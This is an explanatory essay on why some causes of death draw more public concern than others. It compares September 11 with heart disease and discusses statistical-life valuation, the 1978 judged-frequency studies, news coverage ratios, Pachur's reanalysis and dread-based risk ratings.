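# Why Some Causes of Death Draw More Concern Than Others: Risk Perception from September 11 to COVID-19

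## What it means to give deaths different weight

Risk perception is the study of how people judge hazards and decide which deserve worry or action. Researchers have known for decades that some causes of death draw far more attention and public money per death than others. Psychologists mostly try to explain the difference, economists try to measure it in money, and philosophers ask whether any of it is defensible.

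The usual example is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed 2,977 people, according to CNN's *September 11 Terror Attacks Fast Facts*. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional official count of 694,708 deaths from heart disease in the United States in 2025, or about 1,900 a day and nearly 58,000 a month. At that rate, heart disease takes a little over a day and a half to kill as many people as the attacks did. *Deaths* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2004), the official report on injury deaths in 2001, lists 700,142 deaths from heart disease that year, more than 230 for every death on September 11. The attacks led to a war in Afghanistan and a new federal department, but no month of heart disease deaths has led to a comparable response.

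Here, the weight of a death means the concern, money or policy priority it receives relative to a death from another cause. By almost any of these measures, a death on September 11 had much more weight than a death from heart disease on the same day. But different measures can rank causes of death differently.

### Four measures of concern

A complaint that people "worry too much about terrorism" may be about any of four things. The first is judged frequency, a person's estimate of how many people die of a cause in a year, which can be checked against death certificates. The second is perceived risk, which is how risky a person rates a hazard or how much it worries them. These ratings usually use a scale with no units, and there are no official figures to check them against. The third is priority, which is how much a person thinks government should spend or do to reduce a risk. The fourth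 is money per death prevented, which is what people would pay, or what a government does pay, to prevent each death.

Someone can know how often each cause of death occurs and still not go by the death count in other judgments. An epidemiologist who knows the mortality tables by heart may worry about terrorism more than its toll suggests because she thinks next year's attack could be far worse than last year's. She may also want the government to make it a high priority because she thinks people can do something about their own blood pressure but nothing about a hijacker. Yet she might pay the same amount for the same reduction in her own risk, whatever the cause. These views are consistent with one another, and none shows that she has her facts wrong.

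Polls are easy to misread for this reason. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) observes that nearly six in ten Americans see international terrorism as a critical threat to the country, although terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023. A respondent who knew that figure could still have given the same answer. The poll is evidence about perceived risk, or perhaps priority, but not about how many deaths respondents think terrorism causes.

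The cost of preventing a death through counter-terrorism is the budget divided by the number of deaths that the spending prevented. Nobody observes that number, so analysts have to estimate it. Dividing the budget by the number of people terrorists killed that year produces an enormous figure, but it does not measure this cost, because a programme that worked perfectly would leave no deaths to divide by.

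### Annual risk by cause

The annual risk of dying from a cause is the number of deaths from it in a year divided by the population. The death rates reported by Ahmad and colleagues imply a US population of about 342 million in 2025, so the annual risk of dying of heart disease was 694,708 ÷ 342,000,000, or roughly 1 in 490.

The table applies the same division to other causes. The 2025 terrorism figure comes from the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, and the 2001 figure is Anderson and colleagues' estimate for September 11 alone. The long-run averages come from the Cato Institute's *Politically Motivated Killers*, a count of everyone terrorists murdered on US soil from 1975 through 2025.

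| Cause (United States) | Deaths in a year | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 2025 | 694,708 | 1 in 490 |
| Cancer, 2025 | 622,832 | 1 in 550 |
| Unintentional injuries, 2025 | 184,265 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Influenza and pneumonia, 2025 | 56,511 | 1 in 6,100 |
| Suicide, 2025 | 48,789 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Homicide other than terrorism, average 1975–2025 | about 20,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Terrorism, 2001 | 2,988 | 1 in 95,000 |
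| Terrorism, average 1975–2025 | 70 | 1 in 4 million |
| Terrorism, 2025 | 28 | 1 in 12 million |
| Terrorism, average 1975–2025, without September 11 | 12 | 1 in 24 million |

The choice of year matters little for heart disease, whose toll was close to 700,000 in 2001, 2024 and 2025, but it matters a great deal for terrorism. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* records one death in North and Central America in 2024 and 28 in 2025, all of them in the United States and half of them in a truck attack in New Orleans. In the Cato Institute data, the median attack killed one person and the mean was 17, because September 11 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 account for 88 percent of all the deaths.

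The estimated annual risk of dying from terrorism depends heavily on the period chosen. Averaged over the 51 years from 1975 through 2025, September 11 accounts for 58 deaths a year. Averaged from 2001 through 2025, it accounts for 119, and a period starting in 2002 leaves it out entirely. Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), put the annual risk in the United States at 1 in 101,000 for 2001 and 1 in 39 million for 2002 to 2016, a difference of nearly four hundredfold. Each choice of period implies a guess about how often something on the scale of September 11 will happen again, and one such event in half a century is little evidence for any guess.

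Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist Justin Fox, who doubts that even 50 years of data need be enough to predict the next year with confidence. They reply that deaths from tornadoes also vary up to twentyfold from year to year, and that such unevenness does not rule out sensible analysis. That seems right as far as it goes, though a twentyfold swing is small beside the one in their own table. (Whether terrorism belongs in a comparison with household accidents at all is a separate dispute, which bears on counter-terrorism spending.)

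Death counts also depend on definitions. Mueller and Stewart, using a research database of attacks, count 117 deaths from terrorism in the United States from 2002 through 2016. CDC's *Deaths from Terrorism in the United States*, which relies on the codes that officials assign to death certificates, lists nine for the same years.

An annual risk is also an average across people, and most people's own risk is higher or lower. According to CDC's *10 Leading Causes of Death, United States, 2024*, 82 percent of those who died of heart disease in 2024 were 65 or older. Among Americans aged 25 to 34, the risk of dying that year was about 1 in 13,000 from heart disease and about 1 in 2,000 from unintentional injury. A thirty-year-old who fears car crashes and overdoses more than heart attacks therefore ranks the risks correctly for the coming year, even though heart disease kills more Americans overall.

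### Statistical deaths and the value of a statistical life

Governments can seldom name the people whose deaths a safety rule will prevent. A statistical death is one expected death among many people who each face a small risk, with no victim known in advance. For example, if 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant this year, the expected number of deaths is one. The actual number may differ. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies from the pollutant, and some chance that two or three people do.

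The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the money a group would give up for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of the 100,000 people would pay $80 to remove the 1 in 100,000 risk, the group would pay $80 × 100,000, so the VSL is $8 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk gives the same answer:

VSL = $80 ÷ (1/100,000) = $8,000,000

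The name misleads people. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation* stresses that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The calculation holds only for small changes in risk. Someone who pays $80 to remove a tiny risk has not agreed to die for $8 million, and probably could not pay $8 million to stay alive.

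An agency estimates how many statistical lives a rule would save and multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life (VSL), according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen. A VSL of $14.2 million is equivalent to assuming that people would pay an average of $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death.

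The VSL measures the benefit of preventing a death, which is different from what a programme costs per death prevented. For example, a regulation that costs $200 million a year and prevents ten expected deaths costs $20 million per death prevented. At a VSL of $14.2 million, preventing those ten deaths is worth $142 million, so on mortality alone the regulation costs more than people would pay for it. A government that adopts it anyway, while turning down cheaper ways to prevent deaths from some other cause, is giving the two kinds of death different weights, whether or not anyone intended to.

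### Counting deaths and counting years

Calling a weight high or low requires a benchmark, and the simplest is to count every expected death equally. A programme that lowers the risk of fatal heart disease by 1 in 100,000 for a million people prevents ten expected deaths. So does a programme that lowers the risk of death in a terrorist attack by 1 in 10 million for 100 million people. Under equal weight the two programmes have the same benefit, so the cheaper one is the better buy. Spending need not be proportional to each cause's death toll, since a rare cause may deserve a lot of money if its deaths are cheap to prevent, and a common one may deserve little if nothing works.

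American regulators mostly follow this rule. EPA recommends one central VSL "regardless of the age, income, or other population characteristics" of the people at risk. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) says the VSL would ideally vary with the type of risk and the people who face it. People may, for instance, pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid an accident. But EPA finds separate estimates for each policy difficult if not impossible to obtain.

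The main variant gives equal weight to each lost year of life, so a death at 30 counts for more than a death at 85. This can reverse the order of two causes. In 2024, according to the same CDC table of leading causes, Alzheimer's disease killed 116,022 Americans, more than twice as many as suicide, which killed 48,824. But only about 1,500 of the people who died of Alzheimer's disease were younger than 65, compared with about 38,300 of those who died by suicide.

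Life expectancy at birth was 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). If everyone who dies before 65 loses the years between the middle of their age group and 79, and everyone who dies at 65 or over loses eight years, whatever the cause, then suicide victims under 65 lose about 1.47 million years and older ones about 80,000. By this measure, suicide accounts for far more lost years than Alzheimer's disease, about 1.56 million compared with 0.94 million.

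Eight years is a guess, but Alzheimer's disease would regain the lead only if the older victims of both causes lost about 14 years each on average. By this method, a person loses that many years by dying on their sixty-fifth birthday.

For other pairs of causes, the order depends on how many years of life one counts as lost when an old person dies. Heart disease killed about three and a half times as many people as unintentional injuries in 2024, and on the same assumptions it still took more years of life, 7.5 million against 5.1 million. Some public health statistics count only the years lost before 65. By that measure injuries took far more, 2.8 million years against 1.3 million, because most people who die of heart disease are 65 or older and are not counted.

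Counting years of life lost instead of deaths also narrows the gap between September 11 and heart disease, though it remains very large. If the average victim of the attacks was about 40, a figure chosen only for illustration, the victims lost some 116,000 years of life. Heart disease, at about 11 years per death, causes the same loss in five and a half days. A further refinement adjusts each lost year for the health the person would have had. The Cato Institute considers that approach defensible for terrorism but does not use it, because it requires detailed information about each victim's age and health.

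The choice between counting deaths and counting years of life recently came up in U.S. federal regulation. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult figure. A strict count of years would give a similar ratio for some pairs of ages. For example, a ten-year-old has 69 years left until age 79, about twice the 34 years left for a 45-year-old. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had objected in 2023 that the proposal had no sound rationale, in a comment quoted in a Federal Register notice (2026). In February 2026 the Commission withdrew the guidance and, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, returned to a single value for all ages.

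## What people think kills others, and what the news reports

The comparisons so far rely on death certificates, which most people never look at. If Americans believed that terrorists killed hundreds of thousands of them a year, that mistake would largely explain their alarm, even if they gave each death roughly equal weight. To find out what people believe, researchers ask them to estimate how many people a cause kills and compare the estimates with official counts.

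### The 1978 experiments

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). Most later claims about what people get wrong in such judgments go back to their results. The list included botulism, which killed about two people a year, and heart disease, which killed 738,000. They left out any cause whose death toll varied widely from year to year, a rule that would have excluded terrorism.

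In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, judged which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and estimated how many times as many. They usually chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they badly misjudged some pairs. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20 percent of the students chose stroke, and on average the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

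People who misjudge the ratio between two causes of death could be wrong about either one, so the researchers asked another 74 people to estimate the yearly number of deaths from each cause. Because few people have any feel for such numbers, the researchers gave each participant one true figure as an anchor. They told 40 participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. People with the larger anchor gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable. The relative sizes were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups' average estimates on a logarithmic scale.

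Lichtenstein and colleagues then plotted the average estimates against the true tolls and fitted a curve. For the group with the motor vehicle anchor, the curve was:

log J = 0.07 (log T)² + 0.03 log T + 2.27

T is the true number of deaths, and J is the curve's estimate for a cause of that size. The curve gives an estimate of about 390 for a cause that kills 90 people a year, and about 3,200 for one that kills 10,000. Estimates rise with the true toll, but far too slowly. The curve crosses the true values at around 800 deaths a year, so people overestimated most causes rarer than that and underestimated nearly all the more common ones. The researchers called this the primary bias.

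Estimates for individual causes also deviated from the curve, which was the secondary bias, and the two groups of participants largely agreed on which causes lay above it and which below. The last column of the table shows this bias as the average estimate divided by the curve's value. The figures come from the group with the motor vehicle anchor.

| Cause | True deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ truth | Estimate ÷ curve |
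|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | about 190 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 7.6 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Fire | 7,380 | 3,814 | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| Drowning | 7,380 | 1,989 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 0.45 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 0.14 | 1.70 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

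The participants estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true number, although textbooks often give homicide as an example of a cause that people overestimate. Their estimate was high only relative to the curve, because they underestimated other common causes by much more. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but they estimated that it killed only a quarter as many. Fire and drowning killed equal numbers, but they thought fire killed nearly twice as many.

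Lichtenstein and colleagues observed that the causes furthest above the curve were sensational, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, and that most of those below it were "undramatic, quiet killers" such as asthma, diabetes and stroke. They did not test this pattern statistically. Lightning does not fit it, because it is a dramatic cause of death but lay further below the curve than diabetes did.

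### The availability heuristic

Their explanation drew on the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had introduced in 1973. People who use this heuristic judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Newspapers are an obvious possible source of this error, since they report murders in detail but seldom report deaths from diabetes.

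To check this, the researchers went through 184 days of the local daily, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, from 1975. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide was more common. People's estimates tended to lie further above the curve for causes with more deaths reported in the newspaper, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups.

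People did not seem able to correct the errors when asked. In a final experiment, the researchers warned participants about publicity and vividness, showed them earlier answers that had been badly wrong, and asked for better ones. On average, 54 percent of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52 percent among participants who got no warning.

None of this shows that the newspaper caused the errors. The students were young, and young people know few others who have died of strokes or stomach cancer and more who have died in car crashes. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested this as a second possible source of the secondary bias, and their data gave it some support. How often people had known someone who died of a cause correlated at about 0.9 with the estimates themselves, well above any newspaper measure. But it poorly predicted which causes lay above the curve, with correlations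 of only 0.19.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrated availability with someone who judges the risk of a heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among people they know. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser pointed out that "availability" had come to cover two different processes. In one, people count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. The news has a large role only in the other, in which people go by how familiar a cause feels. That familiarity depends on how often they have come across the word for it, for example in print.

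Hertwig and colleagues tested both in Germany, alongside two accounts that do not involve availability. Recall from one's own circle explained people's judgments well, and so did a theory in which people keep a roughly accurate tally of deaths but their estimates drift towards the average because memory is noisy. Familiarity explained them less well. The noisy-memory theory predicts the flattened curve of the primary bias even without news coverage, so only the secondary bias remains as possible evidence that coverage distorts what people believe.

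### What news outlets cover

The evidence about news coverage is much less open to dispute. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two of the researchers behind the 1978 study, published a companion paper on how newspapers covered causes of death. In a passage quoted by the web project *Charting Death*, they reported about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases combined, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. According to the passage as quoted, diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. The death rates in the 1978 study give a ratio of about 92, so the 1,000 is probably an error for 100. Even with a ratio of 92, newspapers ran about 280 times as many articles per death on homicide as on disease.

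Recent counts cover far more articles. Isch's *Death in the news* summarises a comparison of monthly US deaths from 14 causes with coverage by major American publishers from 1999 to 2020. The comparison used 823,406 articles, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. A terrorism death therefore got about 11,600 times as many articles as a heart disease death, in a period that includes September 11.

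Isch also found that outlets write only slightly more about a cause when it starts to kill more people. Changes in deaths accounted for about 2 percent of the changes in coverage. This is harder to excuse than the gap between causes, because a sharp rise in deaths from a disease is surely news, even if an editor can reasonably say that a heart attack is not.

Our World in Data made a similar comparison for 2023, using 15 causes that accounted for 76 percent of American deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of those deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. The three outlets differed much less from one another than from the death statistics, so political slant explains little of the imbalance.

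A simpler explanation is novelty. Heart disease kills about the same number of Americans every day, so the headline would never change. A murder is a new event with a named victim, and readers click on stories about it. Our World in Data blames both readers and outlets, but does not argue that coverage should match the death statistics exactly.

### The coverage ratio for terrorism

The coverage ratio in that analysis is a cause's share of articles divided by its share of deaths, so a ratio of 1 would mean that coverage was proportional to deaths. In the *New York Times*, the ratio was 43 for homicide and over 18,000 for terrorism.

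The terrorism ratio is very sensitive to small changes in terrorism's share of deaths. Terrorists killed 16 people in the United States in 2023, or 0.00068 percent of the 2,350,117 deaths from all 15 causes. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) gives terrorism's share of *New York Times* coverage as 18 percent. Dividing 18 by 0.00068 gives about 26,000, well above the published ratio, which looks like the result of rounding the share of deaths up to 0.001 percent before dividing.

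A larger problem is that the articles counted were not necessarily about the deaths counted. Our World in Data counted deaths on American soil, but it counted articles about terrorism anywhere, including terrorism in wars. Its search terms for terrorism included "hostage", "extremism" and "car bomb". In October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages, and American outlets covered the attack heavily for weeks. Articles on court cases, foiled plots and security policy could also count. Other causes of death have the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, an article on the price of insulin counted towards diabetes.

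With the share of coverage held at 18 percent, the ratio depends only on the number of deaths, D:

ratio = 0.18 × 2,350,117 ÷ D

Adding the deaths in Israel to the 16 in the United States lowers the ratio to about 350. Using 70 deaths, the American average for 1975 to 2025, gives about 6,000, and using the September 11 death toll gives about 140. Our World in Data calculated a ratio of almost 4,000 in an earlier analysis, published in 2019.

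The article count can also be corrected. If nine in ten of the terrorism articles concerned foreign attacks or policy, excluding them would leave terrorism with about 2 percent of the remaining coverage, and the ratio would still be around 3,000. American news therefore does give domestic terrorism far more space than its death toll would suggest, but the figure of 18,000 is not very reliable. The ratio for homicide is much more reliable because its denominator is large and changes slowly.

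The choice of outlets matters less. Our World in Data repeated the search on more than 200 national US news sources and found slightly less coverage of terrorism and slightly more of cancer and COVID-19, but the overall pattern was similar. Coverage still did not match deaths in a version that used global causes of death, including malaria and tuberculosis.

### Pachur's reanalysis

For decades, researchers took the findings that news outlets exaggerate dramatic deaths and that people overestimate them, and concluded that the news coverage causes the overestimation. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, noticed that almost all the evidence for the overestimation came from the 1978 study, which had not tested it statistically.

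Pachur searched 816 articles for studies that had repeated the exercise with at least half of the original 41 causes and had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Only the German study by Hertwig and colleagues and a Swiss study that Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann published in 2012 qualified. With the original, this made three datasets with 74, 45 and 85 participants.

Pachur next classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as nondramatic, based on what the original researchers had written, and left out suicide and deaths from pregnancy and childbirth. This method may be somewhat circular, because the original researchers called several causes sensational after seeing that people had overestimated them. As a check, 250 Americans rated how dramatic they found each cause on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the classification (a correlation of 0.70), and Pachur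 ran every analysis once with the classification and once with the ratings.

To put deaths, estimates and coverage on one scale, Pachur turned each into a relative rank:

relative rank = (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

A cause ranked r among N causes, counting from the rarest, scores (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1), so the rarest scores 0 and the most common scores 1. In the 1978 data, homicide ranked 29th of 41 by actual deaths, so it scored 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. In the estimates of the group given the motor vehicle anchor, it ranked 34th and scored 0.825, which was 0.125 too high. Their score for diabetes was 0.175 too low. Pachur calculated these differences for every cause, did the same for media coverage, and tested whether dramatic causes had larger differences than nondramatic ones after allowing for how common each cause was.

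The answers are Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if drama makes a difference as if it makes none. A factor of one eighth means the reverse, and anything between one third and 3 is weak evidence either way. Each cell of the table gives the result for the two-way classification first, then the result for the ratings.

| Dataset | Participants | Drama and media coverage | Drama and people's estimates |
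|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747; 28,120 | 8.2; 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9; 62 | 0.22; 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941; 19,907 | 0.22; 0.07 |
| All three | 204 | 2,430; 210,914 | 0.14; 0.20 |

The media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three countries, though the German result is weak under the two-way classification. People overestimated dramatic deaths only in the 1978 data. In Germany and Switzerland, and in the three datasets combined, the evidence favours no difference. In a list of 41 causes, being dramatic moved a cause up about ten places in media coverage and about one place in people's estimates.

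Pachur then tested whether the estimates were linked to deaths among people's own family, friends and acquaintances, which all three studies had asked about. Across the three, the Bayes factor was 120 for a link with these deaths and 0.17 for a link with media coverage. People did not report disproportionately many dramatic deaths in their own circles. The deaths they reported matched the national statistics somewhat better than media coverage did, which made those deaths a fairly good guide.

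This result seriously weakens the standard account, but it is less decisive than some reports suggest. In a press release, *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought*, the Technical University of Munich said that the study "debunked" the old assumption and that further datasets confirmed the result. Those eight datasets contained people's estimates but no measure of coverage. Most of them individually favoured no effect or were inconclusive, including two online experiments from 2020. When Pachur pooled all eleven datasets, however, the Bayes factors were 0.40 and 0.67, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard. With the drama ratings, the estimated effect was small, but its 95 percent interval excluded zero. Drama seems to distort people's estimates a little or not at all, and certainly far less than it distorts the news.

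Comparing ranks also hides the size of people's errors. A person who thinks a cause kills ten times as many people as it does will show no error if the cause keeps its place in the order. Pachur acknowledges this, but replies that the method can detect the effect, because it did so in the 1978 data. The analysis also uses group averages, which can hide differences between individuals, although the German and Swiss researchers reached similar conclusions from individual data. A bigger limitation here is that none of these lists included terrorism, the cause with the most disproportionate coverage, so they cannot show whether people overestimate deaths from it.

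Some evidence points the other way. Ipsos' *Why do you think fewer people die from disease* reports a survey in which 16,000 people in 32 countries guessed the share of deaths from each cause. The average guess was 11 percent for cardiovascular disease, which caused 32 percent of deaths, and 10 percent for transport injuries, which caused 2 percent. Much of this error is the primary bias again, since people dividing 100 percent among many causes tend to give too much to the small ones.

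But people also ranked some causes in the wrong order, which a flattened curve alone would not produce. They thought transport injuries killed twice as many people as neurological disorders such as dementia, when neurological disorders actually killed more than four times as many as transport injuries. They also ranked cancer above heart disease. Respondents said that transport accidents and violence were among the causes they saw most often in the news, while cancer and heart disease had most often affected them personally. That fits the old account better than Pachur's.

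People's estimates also fit a third explanation, the age of those who die. Theo Vos, a health statistician whom Ipsos quotes, notes that people underestimated the causes that kill the old and overestimated those that kill the young. Car crashes and violence are dramatic and also kill people early, so a survey would need to separate age from drama to show which one misleads people.

### How coverage can raise worry without changing estimates

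Suppose a woman reads ten articles about one attack in which 14 people died. She knows they all describe the same attack, so if someone asks how many people terrorists kill in a year, she can ignore the number of articles and give a low figure. But she has also read about the victims' families and the failures of the police, and she may be more frightened of an attack, or angrier about it, than she was last week. Her perceived risk would then have risen without any change in her judged frequency.

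According to Pachur, people seem to keep track of where their examples come from and to discount those from the news when estimating how many people die from a given cause. They need not discount the same examples when judging how worried they are. Pachur explicitly leaves open the possibility that the media affect worry and political priorities.

The content of coverage could matter as much as its quantity. Isch analysed 1,540 articles, about 100 on each cause. Articles on homicide, terrorism and similar causes used more negative and threatening language and often discussed laws and policies as remedies. Articles on chronic disease were more neutral and mostly discussed what individuals could do, such as exercising or eating less. Even a regular reader who knew exactly how many people die of each cause could conclude that the government should deal with murder, while people with diabetes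 should deal with the disease themselves.

Direct evidence that news coverage raises worry is limited. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey cited by Our World in Data, 33 percent of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely or never did. But frightened people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous neighbourhoods have reason both to follow it and to worry. Pachur describes two older studies with mixed results. One found differences in perceived risk between Americans and Hungarians that matched differences in their media. The other followed changes in coverage over time and found no matching changes in perceived risk.

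To learn why people worry, researchers have therefore had to ask about more than death tolls. Examples include ratings of dread and Jeffrey Friedman's survey of 100 risks.

### News coverage and disaster relief

Coverage can also affect what governments do, regardless of what the public believes about the number of deaths. The best evidence comes from natural disasters abroad. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) begins with two storms in India. In May 1999, a storm killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, a storm of similar size had made the evening broadcasts. Two days later, the American ambassador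 declared a disaster, which released relief money.

Two storms cannot show that news coverage increases aid, and a simple comparison of many disasters would not show much either. The worst disasters attract both reporters and aid, so coverage and aid would rise together even if officials never watched the news. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used competing news, which changes how much coverage a disaster gets but not how much help its victims need. One measure was whether the disaster coincided with the Olympic Games, which took up an average of 3.6 network news stories a day. The other was the number of minutes that broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. That number peaks when a story such as the O. J. Simpson verdict dominates the news.

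Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10 percent of them, and the US government sent relief to 19 percent. Disasters were less likely to receive relief when they coincided with the Olympics or other big stories, even after allowing for the numbers killed and affected. If competing news affects relief only by reducing coverage of a disaster, then comparing the drop in relief with the drop in coverage shows how much coverage itself affects relief. They describe that effect as "large and significant".

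The argument depends on that condition, and a political crisis might violate it by both filling the evening news and keeping officials too busy to deal with a flood. The Olympics are a better test because they have little to do with an embassy's work. Eisensee and Strömberg deliberately avoided elections and disasters within the United States.

They also calculated how many deaths it takes for different disasters to get television coverage. For every person killed by a volcanic eruption, a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage. A disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. The reasons for this regional gap are uncertain. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events Such as Disasters* (2025) notes that distance, cultural ties or economic ties might explain it.

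News media outside the United States also favor certain kinds of disaster. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, examined 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign outlets gave more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. They also gave more attention to disasters that killed more people, so disaster reporting is somewhat more proportionate than coverage of causes of death within the United States.

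Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell how coverage leads to relief. Viewers might lobby their representatives, or politicians might want credit for helping victims voters have just seen. Officials might also take a news report as a sign that the public cares, or the broadcast might make people care more. These explanations could each be true even if everyone knew how many people died. An ambassador deciding whether to declare a disaster could look up the death toll of either Indian storm.

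## Dread and the feeling of risk

People can know roughly how many deaths a hazard causes and still rate it as riskier than one that kills more. In the late 1970s, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues tried to find out what else affects these ratings. In their approach, the psychometric method, people rate many hazards on the same scales, and researchers look for patterns in the average answers.

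### The psychometric method

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) covered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, surgery, motor vehicles and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with almost the same wording and printed the questions.

Some participants judged the benefits of each item and others judged its risk of death. Those judging risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item scored 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one. Everyone then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales. Four covered whether the risk is new, whether its effects are delayed, whether scientists know it precisely, and whether the people exposed know it precisely. The other five covered whether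 people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill or care can prevent harm, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Answers on these scales overlap a good deal. For example, people tend to think they can control the risks they take voluntarily. Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace many scales with a few factors. The researcher averages everyone's ratings of each hazard on each of the nine scales, then finds the weighted combination of the nine averages that captures the most variation among hazards. This combination is the first factor, and the second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A scale's correlation with a factor is its loading, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of the variation that the factor accounts for.

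Two factors were enough to summarize the 1978 data, and Slovic's 1987 review gave them the names and descriptions that most later writers use. Dread covers hazards that people cannot control, that kill many at once, that are usually fatal and that cause gut-level fear. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

*Rating the Risks*, a companion paper from the same research group, reported that people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful. Terrorism was not among the 30 items, but it would presumably score high on dread. Its victims do not choose the risk, can do little to avoid it and may die in large numbers, while driving has few of these features.

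### Lay and expert ratings

*Rating the Risks* compared four groups: League members, students, members of the Active Club (a service club), and experts. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, and Active Club members ranked it eighth. The experts rated nuclear power much less risky than the three lay groups did, but rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power riskier.

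Technical estimates of annual deaths existed for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded the experts used "risk" to mean annual deaths. The experts' ratings had no relation to any of the nine scales. Lay ratings correlated only moderately with the death estimates.

Lay people might have been wrong about the number of deaths, or they might have meant something other than deaths by "risk". To separate these explanations, the researchers asked them how many people each item would kill in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Their risk ratings for nuclear power were out of proportion to the deaths they expected in an average year. But almost 40 percent of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. *Rating the Risks*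 concludes that this potential for disaster accounts for much or all of the discrepancy.

For the full list, ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly. Lay ratings therefore reflected more than bad guesses about mortality, but they also depended partly on beliefs about numbers, which could be wrong. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year, which implies less than one expected death in 500 years. A person who thought an accident killing 100,000 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would expect an average of 100 deaths a year. The survey measured how large a disaster people imagined but not how probable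 they thought it was, so it cannot show how much of their alarm came from each belief.

### The 2013 repeat

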